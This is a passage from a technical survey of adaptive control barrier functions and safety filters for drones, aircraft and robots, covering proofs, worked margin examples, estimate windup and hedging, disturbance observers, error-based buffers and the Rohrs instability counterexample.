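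The tightened set contains the states with h(x) ≥ m. The new filter condition is

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u − Y(x)θ̂) ≥ −α(h(x) − m),

with the same adaptation law as before. The designer can choose the margin first, in which case the gain must be at least ϑ²/(2m). A thin margin therefore requires fast adaptation.

### The proof

The error θ̃ changes at the same rate as the estimate, because θ is constant. The rate of change of H is therefore

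dH/dt = ∇h·(f + gu − Yθ) − θ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹(dθ̂/dt).

Writing θ as θ̂ − θ̃ separates what the filter knows from what it doesn't:

dH/dt = ∇h·(f + gu − Yθ̂) + θ̃ᵀ(Yᵀ∇h − Γ⁻¹(dθ̂/dt)).

The adaptation law makes the second bracket zero, so the unknown error drops out whatever its value. The filter condition bounds the remaining term below by −α(h − m). No error can exceed ϑ, so h − m ≤ H, and α is an increasing function, which gives

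dH/dt ≥ −α(h − m) ≥ −α(H).

This is the ordinary barrier condition for H. If H starts non-negative, it stays non-negative, and so does h = H + ½θ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹θ̃. With several parameters, the inequality h − m ≤ H holds if Γ is diagonal. Otherwise, the designer should set m to the largest penalty that any error in the range can produce.

The proof requires the estimate to stay within the known range, since otherwise the error could exceed ϑ. The projection used in the compensator can keep it there. The projection never moves the estimate away from the true value, so it never decreases dH/dt.

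Lopez and colleagues conclude at the end of their proof that h never falls below m. Liu and colleagues dispute this step because H can be non-negative while h − m is negative. With α(h) = h, Γ = 2 and a margin of 25 cm, a drone that starts at 25 cm in a downdraught of 1 m/s, with an initial estimate of zero, sinks to 6 cm before it recovers, so the margin is not a guaranteed clearance. In *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions*, Lopez and Slotine (2022) restate the theorem as protecting only the original set, and add that a state below the margin returns towards it.

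### What the estimate does in the downdraught

The drone's downdraught lies between 0 and 1 m/s, so the largest possible error is 1 m/s. The margin is then 25 cm at a gain of 2 and 2.5 cm at a gain of 20. With α(h) = h, the filter is

u ≥ θ̂ + m − x.

At a gain of 2, the estimate rises from zero to 1 m/s in half a second, and the projection then stops it. It does the same in still air, in a light downdraught and in a strong one. The adaptation law uses the state, the regressors and the gradient of the barrier, but does not compare predicted with measured motion, so it cannot identify θ. It moves the estimate in whichever direction makes the estimated model look more dangerous, which here is always upwards. If the drone also had a ceiling and a single smooth barrier covered both floor and ceiling, the estimate would rise in the lower half of the room and fall in the upper half.

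This filter is therefore safe because it is biased toward caution. After the first half-second, it is u ≥ 1.25 − x, which is the fixed worst-case filter, u ≥ 1 − x, with an extra 25 cm of margin. In still air it holds the drone at 1.25 m, whereas the fixed filter would hold it at 1 m. The adaptive filter is more permissive than the fixed one only for the first 0.375 seconds, or the first 0.05 seconds at a gain of 20. The fixed filter is the better choice for this drone because it has no gain to tune and its guarantee doesn't depend on where the estimate starts.

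Nearly all the improvement from set-membership identification comes from narrowing the range, and a fixed filter can use the narrower range too. If identification narrows it to between 0.3 and 0.5 m/s, the margin at a gain of 2 falls from 25 cm to 1 cm, and the adaptive filter settles at u ≥ 0.51 − x. A fixed filter that uses the top of the same range enforces u ≥ 0.5 − x, which is nearly the same constraint.

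Adaptation is more useful when the regressors are small for most of a run, because the estimate then doesn't go straight to its limit. It is also more useful when the estimator learns from prediction errors, or when the right barrier depends on the unknown parameters.

### The aircraft simulation

Lopez and colleagues tested the filter on a simplified model of an aircraft that pitches up through half a loop. The pitch rate q obeys

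dq/dt = u − kq − 0.8ℓ sin(2a),

where a is the angle between the wing and the airflow. The damping k could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, and the aerodynamic coefficient ℓ anywhere from −3 to 1. The true values were 0.2 and −1. The constraint was a pitch rate of at most 50 degrees per second.

Without set-membership identification, the new filter was about as conservative as the one with the flat barrier, but its commands were smooth while the other's chattered. With identification, the aircraft used 97.9 per cent of the permitted pitch rate. Identification shrank the range for k by 63.0 per cent and the range for ℓ by 90.5 per cent.

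The margin formula explains most of this. The gain was 20, so if rates are in radians per second, the initial margin is (0.7² + 4²)/40, or 0.41, which is about 24 degrees per second. Nearly half of the permitted range was inside the margin at the start. With the final ranges, the margin is 0.3 degrees per second. Almost all of the initial margin comes from ℓ because its range is much wider than k's, so identifying ℓ mattered far more than identifying k.

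How much the ranges shrink depends on the manoeuvre. In a second test, the aircraft followed a gentle pitching oscillation with a pitch-rate limit of 20 degrees per second in each direction. The range for k shrank by only 16.5 per cent and that for ℓ by 77.3 per cent, because the motion did not vary the pitch rate enough relative to the lift to separate the two effects.

In both tests, the filter's model had the correct formula, and its parameters were constant and within the assumed ranges. Lopez and colleagues did not test a fixed worst-case filter that used the identified ranges, so the simulations don't show how much of the benefit came from the adaptation law and how much from the identification.

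### Learning from prediction errors

An adaptation law can keep its cautious push and also learn. Lopez and Slotine add a second term, proportional to the difference between the measured rate of change of the state and the rate that the estimated model predicts. For the drone, the law becomes

dθ̂/dt = Γ − β(θ̂ − θ),

where β is a learning gain. (The filter doesn't know θ, but the measured climb rate reveals θ̂ − θ.) The extra term adds a non-negative quantity to dH/dt, so the safety proof still works. The estimate now settles Γ/β above the true value instead of running to its limit. With Γ = 2 and β = 20, that is a bias of 0.1 m/s.

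The bias gives some protection against a faulty instrument, but it is small. A sensor that reads climb rates 0.1 m/s too high would cancel it, and the theorem assumes exact measurements.

*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* makes the cautious push depend on danger. More precisely, *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* replaces h in the composite function with a logarithmic term, −ln(h/(1 + h)), which grows without limit as h approaches zero. The resulting adaptation law divides the push by h(1 + h). Leaving out a further term that stabilises the machine at a target, the drone's estimate follows

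dθ̂/dt = Γ(1/(x(1 + x)) − γ(θ̂ − θ)).

With γ = 20, the estimate settles 0.025 m/s above the true value when the drone is at a height of 1 m. At 10 cm, it would settle 0.45 m/s above the true value, or at the edge of the permitted range if it reached that first. The filter is then u ≥ θ̂ − αx, with no fixed margin.

This design also removes the need for a minimum gain. The logarithm is infinite at the boundary, and the proof shows that the composite function can't become infinite in finite time, so any positive gain works. In practice, a low gain may let the machine come extremely close to the boundary before the estimate reacts, and there the law requires changes too fast for a sampled computer to follow.

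The table compares the designs for a drone that starts at half a metre with an estimate of zero and a policy command of zero. The estimate can't exceed 1 m/s, α is 1 per second and Γ is 2.

| Filter | Still air | θ = 0.6 m/s | θ = 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed worst case, u ≥ 1 − x | climbs to 1 m | sinks to 0.4 m | sinks towards 0 |
| First adaptive filter, u ≥ θ̂ | climbs without limit | climbs without limit | sinks to 0.25 m |
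| Tightened set, u ≥ θ̂ + 0.25 − x | climbs to 1.25 m | settles at 0.65 m | settles at 0.25 m |
| Tightened set, with learning (β = 20) | stays at 0.5 m | settles at 0.35 m | settles at 0.25 m |
| Logarithmic barrier, with learning (γ = 20) | stays at 0.5 m | settles at 0.2 m | sinks towards 0 |

Only the two filters that learn from prediction errors do not interfere with the drone in still air. They need a measurement or estimate of the state's rate of change, which includes acceleration for a machine with mass. The logarithmic design also requires the command to affect the first derivative of h at every safe state. This rules out a single smooth barrier for both a floor and a ceiling, because the barrier's gradient is zero halfway between them. In simulations of a car, a wheeled robot and a planar drone, the logarithmic design used about as much of the safe set as methods that had the exact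 model.

### Constraints that the command affects only later

Cohen and Belta (2022), in *High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, extend adaptive filters to constraints such as a drone's height, which a thrust command affects only through the second derivative. Suppose the drone's upward speed is v and dv/dt = u − θ, where θ is now an unknown downward acceleration between 0 and 1 m/s². The designer forms a second barrier from the first and its derivative,

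ψ = v + α₁x,

and keeps ψ non-negative. This limits the rate of descent to α₁ times the height, so the drone can't reach the floor. Applying the usual condition to ψ gives

u ≥ θ̂ + ν(t) − (α₁ + α₂)v − α₁α₂x.

The buffer ν(t) is a computed upper limit on the estimation error. It starts at the largest error that the known range permits, and shrinks as

ν(t) = ν(0) exp(−γ∫λ dt),

where λ measures how well the recorded data distinguish the parameters. The estimator stores short records of the motion and repeatedly adjusts θ̂ to fit all of them. Each record covers a short window, as in the set-membership method of Cohen and colleagues, so the filter doesn't need to measure acceleration. For the drone, one half-second record gives λ = 0.25. At a learning gain of 10, the buffer then shrinks by 92 per cent in a second.

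The filter is safe because θ̂ + ν is never below the true θ, even though this adaptation law does not push θ̂ toward cautious values. If the data are uninformative, λ is zero and the buffer ν stays the same size. The weakness is that ν depends on the amount and variety of the data but not on how well the model fits them. A gust or sensor fault that the model omits can shift the estimate while ν keeps shrinking, and the computed limit would then be wrong.

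Cohen and Belta compared their filter with a fixed version that had the same buffer but no learning. A simulated robot with unknown friction had to reach a target past two round obstacles. Both filters kept the robot clear of the obstacles in all four uncertainty ranges tested. With the wider ranges, the fixed filter drove the robot away from its target, while the adaptive filter let it reach the target every time with little change in its path. This is much better evidence for adaptation than the hovering drone provides, because here a permanent worst-case buffer kept the robot from reaching its target.

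They also balanced a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 45 degrees of upright, with gravity and damping both unknown. Without the filter, the pendulum had to tip over before an adaptive controller had enough data to stabilise it. With the filter, the pendulum stayed within its limits while the controller learned.

### Parameters that move the safe set

Cohen and Belta assume that no unknown parameter appears in the chain of derivatives before the command does. A downdraught on a drone with a thrust command violates this, because the air shifts the climb rate directly. With dx/dt = v − θ and dv/dt = u, the second barrier is

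v − θ + α₁x,

which contains θ. The filter has to use θ̂ instead, so each increase in the estimate lowers the barrier even if the drone hasn't moved.

The earlier adaptive filters handle this by replacing θ̂ in the filter condition with θ̂ − Γ∂h/∂θ. The correction accounts for the movement of the barrier, but the designer now has to find a barrier for a machine whose equations contain that same barrier. Lopez and Slotine let the designer find a barrier for each parameter value as if that value were known, and then adjust the adaptation gain during operation. The gain becomes Γ times a scaling factor s, which starts at 1 and may rise to a fixed maximum. The composite function is

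H = s(h + η) − θ̃²/(2Γ),

where η is a small positive constant. When a change in the estimate lowers h, the factor s rises by just enough to keep s(h + η) unaffected by it.

The factor can compensate only up to its maximum. One of the functions they suggest ranges from 1 to about 2.5, so it can compensate for changes in the estimate that reduce h + η by at most about 60 per cent. They propose resetting the factor or making it decay, but they have not analysed the reset, and with decay the guarantee holds only for a slightly larger set. The last step of their proof also treats sη as if it were constant. When s is rising, the inequality guarantees only that h stays above −η, so a designer should add η to the safety margin.

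A more serious limitation comes from the definition of safety that Taylor and Ames introduced and later work kept. For a barrier that depends on parameters, the theorem guarantees that the state stays in the safe set computed from the current estimate, which may be wrong. In the drone example, the filter keeps v − θ̂ + α₁x non-negative. If the real downdraught is 0.6 m/s stronger than the estimate, the drone can still be descending at 0.6 m/s when it reaches the floor. The version of the theorem for constraints with several derivatives assumes that keeping the later barrier non-negative also protects the original constraint. The designer has to show this separately, for instance by checking that every estimate in the range gives a set that contains only physically safe states.

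The condition of Lopez and Slotine is also better suited to computer search. It is linear in the command when the barrier is fixed, and linear in the barrier when the controller is fixed, provided α is a constant multiple, as it usually is. An algorithm can therefore alternate between improving the barrier and improving the controller. The older correction multiplies one derivative of the barrier by another, so the condition is no longer linear in the barrier and the search becomes non-convex. Lopez and Slotine leave open whether such a search scales to machines with many states and whether its results can be certified.

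### Sampled computers and disturbances

The continuous-time theorems assume that the filter reacts instantly and that the parameters explain the whole of the model error. Liu and colleagues remove both assumptions by working with a machine that moves in steps and receives a bounded disturbance w at each one. For the drone with time step T,

x(next) = x + T(u − θ) + w.

The barrier condition limits how far the barrier's value may fall in a single step. Before comparing the predicted change with this limit, the filter subtracts allowances for the worst disturbance, the estimation error and the next change in the estimate. The function α that sets the limit must satisfy α(r) < r for positive r, so that a positive barrier value can't fall below zero in one step.

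Suppose T is 0.1 s, there is no disturbance, and the estimate is steady at 0.5 m/s with a range of 0 to 1 m/s. The model then predicts a change of 0.1(u − 0.5) metres, and the allowance for estimation error subtracts another 0.05 m. The total is 0.1(u − 1), the same value a worst-case filter would use. The adaptive filter is therefore conservative from the first step, and it becomes more permissive only as the range shrinks or the estimate improves.

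That makes the estimator a separate component. It has to supply a set that contains the true parameters, a point estimate from that set, and a limit on how much the estimate can change in one step. The proof doesn't depend on how the estimator computes these, so an engineer can replace it without redesigning the filter. The Lyapunov-style designs don't allow this, since their proofs depend on one particular adaptation law.

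In the car-following simulation, the controller beneath the filter tried to hold 30 m/s behind a car travelling at about 22 m/s. Without a filter, the following car broke the distance constraint. It kept the constraint with the adaptive filter, with a worst-case filter and with a robust adaptive planner. Liu and colleagues report that the worst-case filter and the planner reacted later and had to brake harder from about seven seconds onwards. The guarantee covers only the sampling instants of a simplified model that holds the speeds constant during each tenth of a second. On a real car, the disturbance bound would have to include the error of that approximation, and the designer would need a further allowance for behaviour between samples.

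## Running adaptation and a safety filter together

Engineers often want both adaptation to hold the drone on course and a safety filter to keep it from hitting the floor. Connecting them carelessly creates a new fault, because the adaptive law can respond to the filter's corrections as if they were model error.

### How the estimate winds up

Many adaptive controllers use a reference model, a simulated machine that responds to commands exactly as the designer wants. The adaptive law adjusts its estimates to reduce the tracking error, which is the difference between the real state and the reference model's state. For a drone with target height r, the reference model could be

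dxₘ/dt = 2(r − xₘ),

and the controller would propose the command uₚ = 2(r − x) + θ̂. If a filter replaces uₚ with u, call the difference v = u − uₚ the override. The tracking error e = x − xₘ and the estimate then follow

de/dt = −2e + (θ̂ − θ) + v,

dθ̂/dt = −Γe.

An override and an estimation error have the same effect on e, so the law adjusts θ̂ in the same way for both. When the filter pushes the drone up, the law lowers θ̂, as it would if the downdraught had been overestimated. This lowers the proposed command, and the filter has to override it by more.

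Suppose Γ is 20, the downdraught is a steady 0.6 m/s, and the estimate is already correct. The target is 20 cm, but the fixed worst-case filter, u ≥ 1 − x, holds the drone at 40 cm. The tracking error stays at 20 cm, so the estimate falls by 4 m/s every second. After ten seconds it is −39 m/s, which would be a hurricane-force updraught. The drone is still safe, because the filter enforces its limit on u. But if the operator now raises the target to 2 m, the drone stays at 40 cm for another 1.7 seconds while the estimate recovers, and then overshoots the target by about 70 cm.

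Projecting the estimate onto the known range of 0 to 1 m/s would limit its error. The estimate would still fall to zero in 0.15 seconds, and its error would equal the true downdraught when the filter stopped intervening.

### Pausing adaptation

Engineers first met this problem with actuators that reach their limits. Farrell, Polycarpou and Sharma (2004) review the remedies in *On-Line Approximation Based Control of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*. The simplest is to stop adapting while the command is limited. This protects the estimate, but they call it ad hoc because it has no proof of stability.

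Pausing adaptation while the filter acts has two practical weaknesses in the drone example. The estimate stays at 0.6 m/s during the pause, but the 20 cm tracking error remains when adaptation restarts and drives the estimate down to about zero within a third of a second. Resetting the reference model to the drone's actual height at restart would prevent this. The second weakness is harder to fix. A drone may spend a long time at the filter's limit, and the paused estimate won't reflect any change in the downdraught during that time.

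### Feeding the override into the reference model

Pseudo-control hedging keeps the adaptation running and changes the reference model instead:

dxₘ/dt = 2(r − xₘ) + v.

The override now enters both equations. Subtracting one from the other gives

de/dt = −2e + (θ̂ − θ),

and v has cancelled. In the example, the reference model also comes to rest at 40 cm, the tracking error stays at zero, and the estimate stays at 0.6 m/s. When the target rises, the drone leaves at once. If the downdraught strengthens while the filter is acting, the estimate follows it.

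Johnson and Calise's 2007 patent, *Adaptive Control System Having Hedge Unit and Related Apparatus and Methods*, computes the hedging signal as the difference between the outputs of two models of the machine, one with the feature that the controller should not adapt to and one without it. Their main use for the signal was actuator limits, where, as *Neural network adaptive control of systems with input saturation* (2001) notes, the controller has to estimate what the actuator actually did. A safety filter is an easier case because it is software, so the controller can read the override exactly.

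Farrell and colleagues leave the reference model alone and correct the error signal that drives adaptation. They compute a variable ξ that accumulates the effect of the override,

dξ/dt = −2ξ + v

in the drone's case, and adapt using e − ξ. This difference obeys the same equation as the hedged error, so the estimate behaves identically. For a machine with two states and unknown dynamics, Farrell and colleagues prove that the corrected errors go to zero, provided that the approximating functions can represent the dynamics exactly. They point out that the proof doesn't cover the actual tracking errors. Hedging has the same limitation. A hedged error of zero means that the estimates fit the motion, and the drone may still be nowhere near its target, so an operator's display should show the override as well.

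The L1 compensator needs neither correction as long as its predictor uses the filter's output as its input. If the predictor used the policy's original command instead, the compensator would include the effect of every override in its wind estimate.

### A fixed-wing aircraft with a learned adaptation law

In September 2026, Raguse, Kracke and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center applied hedging to a safety filter in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*. A conventional controller, designed from the nominal model, flies the aircraft, and reinforcement learning supplies the adaptation law. This reverses the usual roles of learning and adaptation, as in the work of Cheng and colleagues, who put a conventional compensator beneath a learned policy.

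The network outputs the rates of change of twelve error estimates, four for each of roll, pitch and yaw, rather than moving the control surfaces directly. On each axis, one estimate is of a constant error, and the other three are of errors proportional to the aileron, elevator and rudder deflections. Projection keeps all the estimates within fixed limits. The network receives the current measurements and the three previous sets so that it can infer from recent motion how the aircraft differs from the model. Its reward penalises deviation from the reference model, large estimates, large corrections and abrupt changes in the rates.

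Let ξ now stand for the aircraft's error relative to its commanded attitude, and ξₘ for the error that the reference model predicts. With a for the adaptive correction, d for the model error and w for the effect of the override,

dξ/dt = Aξ + B(a + d − w),

dξₘ/dt = Aξₘ − Bw.

The mismatch that drives learning is ξ − ξₘ, and in its equation w cancels:

d(ξ − ξₘ)/dt = A(ξ − ξₘ) + B(a + d).

Raguse and colleagues can therefore train the network without accounting for the filter. But the cancellation removes only the direct effect of the override. If an aileron is weaker than the model assumes, the model error d is proportional to the deflection, so the filter changes d when it changes the deflection. The correction a must use the deflection after filtering, as it does in their design.

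Raguse and colleagues trained the network for 130 million steps and tested it on one simulated flight, in which the aircraft turned through 100 degrees and back, climbed from 500 to 750 m, and sped up from 30 to 40 m/s. The filter had to keep roll and pitch within 30 degrees and limit the rates of rotation. The conventional controller alone followed the pitch command poorly and exceeded the roll limit. With the learned adaptation, the filter and hedging, the aircraft followed its commands accurately except at around 35 and 65 seconds, when following them would have broken the limits, so the filter intervened. Without hedging, the estimates grew until they reached the projection limits, and Raguse and colleagues warn that this could degrade stability.

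The results come from a numerical simulation, with no flight test. They support hedging more strongly than the learned law, because the comparison leaves out a conventional adaptive law on the same aircraft. There is also no proof that the network's rates reduce the mismatch, so the safety argument must depend on the filter.

### A disturbance observer for the filter

The filter gets its own estimate of the model error from a disturbance observer, which runs independently of the network and needs no formula for the error. For the drone, write the motion as dx/dt = u + d, where d = −θ. The observer has one internal variable z and a gain L:

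d̂ = z + Lx,

dz/dt = −L(d̂ + u).

Differentiating the first line and substituting the second gives

dd̂/dt = −L(d̂ + u) + L(u + d) = L(d − d̂).

The estimate moves towards the true value at rate L, and the observer never needs a measurement of the climb rate. The residual ε = d − d̂ shrinks at the same rate but receives a push whenever d changes. If d changes at a rate of at most D,

|ε(t)| ≤ |ε(0)| exp(−Lt) + (D/L)(1 − exp(−Lt)).

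In the long run, the residual is at most D/L, where D is the disturbance's maximum rate of change and L is the observer gain. For a downdraught that changes by at most 1 m/s each second and a gain of 10 per second, this bound is 0.1 m/s.

Once the initial error has decayed, the filter can use u ≥ θ̂ + 0.1 − x. This lets the drone descend to 10 cm in a steady downdraught of any strength, whereas the fixed worst-case filter stops it at 1 m in still air.

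If the initial estimate is wrong by 1 m/s, the bound on the residual is still 0.43 m/s after a tenth of a second and falls to 0.11 m/s after half a second. Raguse and colleagues cover this initial period with an extra constant that the designer tunes. To cover the drone's worst start, the constant would have to be 0.9 m/s, and the total margin would then equal the fixed filter's for the whole flight. The designer can avoid this by using the decaying formula as the margin or by running the observer for a second before the drone approaches the floor.

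A higher gain reduces the residual but amplifies measurement errors, because the estimate includes the measured height multiplied by the gain L. At a gain of 10, a sudden 1 cm error in the measured height shifts the estimate by 0.1 m/s, which uses up the entire margin. At a gain of 50, the residual is 0.02 m/s, but the same error shifts the estimate by 0.5 m/s.

The rate limit D can also depend on the controller. With a weak aileron, the model error changes as fast as the aileron moves, and a filter that intervenes sharply moves the aileron fast. Raguse and colleagues assume that D is finite, but an assessor would want a value for D that covers the filter's behaviour.

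### Filtering the target instead of the command

The conflict disappears if the filter changes the reference command before the controller receives it. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) takes this approach for aircraft. Its filter computes the nearest reference command that keeps the controlled aircraft within its limits, and leaves the control law unchanged. Control engineers call this general approach a reference governor. The machine and the reference model both receive the altered command, so the filter's change does not cause a tracking error.

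*Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* compares filtering the command with filtering the reference on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly round a sphere. Two adaptive filters on the command, one from Taylor and Ames and one from later work by Lopez and Slotine, avoided the sphere but followed oscillating paths. A filter on the reference gave a smoother path. The paper attributes the oscillations to the adaptive controller and the adaptive filter working against each other. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison did not include a run with hedging, which would have tested it.

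This kind of filter keeps the reference model safe, but the real machine's state may differ from the model's. In the same simulation, the quadrotor hit the sphere when the reference filter made no allowance for that difference.

Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2023), in *Safe and Stable Adaptive Control for a Class of Dynamic Systems*, used a fixed buffer. Their guarantee holds only if the machine keeps well away from the boundary until adaptation has settled, so it assumes safety during the very period when the model is least reliable. They also replaced the constant α in the barrier condition with

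α₀ exp(−(cη)²),

where η is the difference between the barrier's values at the real and reference states and c is a tuning constant. The reference model may then approach the boundary only slowly while the two states disagree. Fisher and colleagues (October 2025) drop the assumption about the early period by making the buffer itself depend on the error.

### The error-based safety buffer

Their starting point is a limit on the tracking error that the designer can compute in advance. With no override, the drone's error equation is de/dt = −2e + (θ̂ − θ). Combine the two errors in

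V = e² + (θ̂ − θ)²/Γ.

When θ is constant, the adaptive law gives dV/dt = −4e², so V never rises and e² can never exceed the initial V. For a machine with several states, a positive definite matrix P (the Lyapunov weight, computed from the reference model) multiplies the tracking error, and the limit is

E₁ = √[(e(0)ᵀPe(0) + ‖θ̂(0) − θ‖²/Γ) / λ_min(P)],

where λ_min(P) is the smallest eigenvalue of P.

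If a drone starts level with its reference model and its estimate may be wrong by up to 1 m/s, then with Γ = 20 and P = 1 the limit is √(1/20), or about 0.22 m. If the downdraught is 1 m/s and the estimate starts at zero, the largest sag is 0.16 m, so the limit is reasonably tight. Halving the limit takes four times the adaptation gain, as with the second radius of the compensator's tube.

The buffer keeps the reference model at least as far inside the safe set as the real machine lags behind it. If the drone is 16 cm below its reference model, the filter keeps the reference model at least 16 cm above the floor. In terms of the barrier, the filter stops

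h(xₘ)² − (h(x) − h(xₘ))² = h(x)(2h(xₘ) − h(x))

from becoming negative. It also keeps h(xₘ) above a small fixed margin δ, so the second factor on the right is positive when the machine reaches the boundary, and h(x) cannot pass below zero.

To enforce this, the filter has to allow for the worst parameters in the known range, because the speed at which the real machine is approaching the boundary is unknown. But that allowance is multiplied by the difference between the two barrier values, so it shrinks to zero as tracking improves, leaving only δ after some finite time.

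The tracking error shrinks even without persistent excitation. Since V falls at a rate of 4e² and cannot become negative, the total squared error over the flight is finite, and the error must decay to zero. The individual parameters need not converge to their true values. The theorem proves that the buffer eventually becomes inactive, but it gives no bound on how long this or the decay of the error takes.

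### What the buffer assumes

One altered command has to protect both the machine and its reference model, which restricts the shape of the safe set. Suppose the drone flies in a horizontal duct only 20 cm high. The drone could be near the bottom while its reference model is near the top, so any command that helps one endangers the other. Fisher and colleagues therefore require that if two reachable states close to the boundary need exactly opposite commands, they lie more than E₁ apart. The duct fails this condition at Γ = 20. It could pass at Γ = 80, where E₁ is 11 cm, if δ is small enough. A designer can check the condition offline by solving an optimisation problem for the smallest distance between such states.

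Fisher and colleagues present the absence of high gains as an advantage over disturbance observers. Their claim is fair in open space, but in a narrow safe set the designer has to raise Γ, narrow the initial parameter range, or cut the narrow part out of the safe set.

The model error must also be matched and have a known formula with constant parameters, and every state must be measurable. An unmatched parameter could appear in the derivatives of h before the command does, as the downdraught did for the drone with a thrust command. The theorem assumes no limit on the size of the command, but real motors have one.

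The method requires little of the source of the desired reference command, except that the command be bounded. A learned policy with a clipped, continuous output might therefore supply it, although Fisher and colleagues do not test one.

### The error-based safety filter

The buffer also requires the strength of each input to be known, so it cannot handle a weak motor or an uncertain mass. For those cases, Fisher and colleagues propose a second design that protects only the real machine and places no condition on the shape of the safe set.

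The filter computes two corrections, one for a machine that already behaves like the reference model because adaptation has succeeded, and one for a machine with the worst parameters in the range. It applies the first far from the boundary, the second very close to it, and a blend in between. The blending zone widens when the tracking error is large.

The safety proof still holds if the zone doesn't depend on the error, because the worst-case correction always applies where h is below δ/3. Widening the zone only smooths the command. With a δ of 3 cm, the drone's worst-case layer would be 1 cm thick. A drone sinking at 1 m/s crosses that in one sample at 100 Hz, a case the continuous-time proof doesn't cover.

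### The simulations

Fisher and colleagues tested both designs on a simulated mass tied to a fixed point by a spring and a damper. The desired path ended inside a round pillar that the mass had to avoid. The spring's stiffness was 1.2 N/m, initially estimated at 0.5, and the damping was 0.9 N per m/s, initially estimated at 2. Both parameters could be anywhere between 0 and 3. The smallest distance between opposing states was 2.00, above the E₁ of 1.41, so the geometric condition held.

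All the designs kept the mass out of the pillar. The filters of Taylor and Ames and of Lopez and colleagues kept it at a distance that depended on the width of the parameter ranges. The error-based buffer and filter let it come closer, and closer still as the tracking error fell. In a second test, the value of the mass was also unknown, between 0.5 and 2.5 kg, so the buffer could not be used. The error-based filter was again the least conservative.

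However, its command chattered as the mass settled near the pillar. Fisher and colleagues attribute this to the 100 Hz update rate, since the chatter disappeared with shorter time steps. Adding set-membership identification also removed the chatter, and it let the mass get much closer to the pillar under the filter of Lopez and colleagues. The error-based designs still came closest, but by a smaller margin than in the first comparison. The width of the blending zone had to be tuned by hand, and the theory offers no method for choosing it.

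### Other margins that shrink

*Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* bounds the difference between the two barrier values directly, using limits on how fast h and its rate of change can vary. Only part of the resulting margin shrinks with the tracking error. For the drone, the same reasoning gives

dxₘ/dt ≥ −xₘ + 3|e| + 1.

The last term is the largest possible estimation error, and it stays even when tracking is perfect. The reference model then can't settle below 1 m, which in still air is no better than the fixed worst-case filter. (The optimisation problem printed in that paper also has two signs reversed relative to its safety condition, so an engineer should implement the condition.)

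Wang and Xu (2023), in *Adaptive Safety-Critical Control for a Class of Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Uncertainties*, address a different hazard of using running estimates in a filter. If a motor's estimated strength passes through zero, there may be no command that satisfies the filter's condition, even though the real motor works. They use fixed nominal values in the condition instead, so the designer can check before operation that a safe command always exists. Their margin depends on the parameter ranges and shrinks only when data narrow them.

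*Safe Adaptive Control With Vanishing Conservativeness for Robotic Systems With Unknown Dynamics* (2026) moves the intervention into the adaptive law. The method makes the smallest change to the parameter update that satisfies both a stability condition and a barrier condition, with a margin based on a computed, time-varying bound on the estimation error. Its tests include a real four-legged robot walking among obstacles.

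| Design | What shrinks the margin | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance observer, Raguse and colleagues | Time since the observer started | Maximum rate of the disturbance divided by the gain |
| Error-based buffer, Fisher and colleagues | Tracking error | A small fixed margin |
| Reference filter, *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* | Tracking error, in part | Terms set by the parameter bounds |
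| Data-based buffer, Cohen and Belta | Varied recordings of the motion | The whole initial buffer, if the data are uninformative |
| Nominal-value filter, Wang and Xu | Narrower parameter ranges | A margin set by those ranges |

The choice depends largely on whether the error is constant. If the downdraught keeps strengthening by 1 m/s each second, the drone settles 5 cm below its reference model under the adaptive law with Γ = 20. An error-based buffer would then never disappear, and the proof behind E₁ would no longer apply because it needs a constant θ. The disturbance observer's margin of 0.1 m/s already allows for that change.

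## Actuator lag, delay, saturation and other dynamics the model omits

Every margin so far, including the disturbance observer's 0.1 m/s, depends on a bound on the model error that the designer states in advance. Slow motors undermine such a bound because the controller itself produces the error. Suppose the drone's actual climb rate v follows the commanded rate u with a time constant τ:

dv/dt = (u − v)/τ.

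The nominal model assumes v = u, so the model error is v − u. If the command jumps by 2 m/s, the error immediately jumps by 2 m/s too, so its rate of change has no finite bound. Making the controller more aggressive in response to large errors in the flight records will make those errors larger.

The size of an error also poorly predicts the harm it does. A small steady push only holds the drone slightly off target, but an error of the same size that follows the drone's commands after a short delay can cause growing oscillations. The tube theorem doesn't cover this case, because it excludes errors that depend on the command.

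### The Rohrs counterexample

By 1980, several adaptive controllers had been proved stable for machines with unknown parameters. The proofs assumed the designer knew the machine's relative degree, roughly the number of integrations between the command and the measured output. An unmodelled motor increases that number. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that the controllers can then become unstable.

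In their example, the designer believes that the output y obeys dy/dt = −y + 2u and wants it to follow the reference model dyₘ/dt = −3yₘ + 3r. The controller is u = k_y y + k_r r, and the ideal gains are −1 and 1.5. With e = y − yₘ, the adaptive law is

dk_y/dt = −ye, dk_r/dt = −re.

The real machine also contains the fast dynamics 229/(s² + 30s + 229), where s stands for differentiation. This component is well damped and settles about fifteen times faster than the part in the model, so most engineers would leave it out. But it changes which gains are safe. On the designer's model, any negative k_y gives a stable loop, however large. On the real machine, the loop with fixed gains has the characteristic polynomial

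s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 − 458k_y,

which is stable only while k_y stays above about −17.

Rohrs and colleagues started the gains at −0.65 and 1.14, where the loop is comfortably stable, and simulated its response to several inputs. They added the disturbance in the table to the measured output.

| Reference r | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability in the run |
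| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | k_y drifts, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 | k_y drifts, then unstable |

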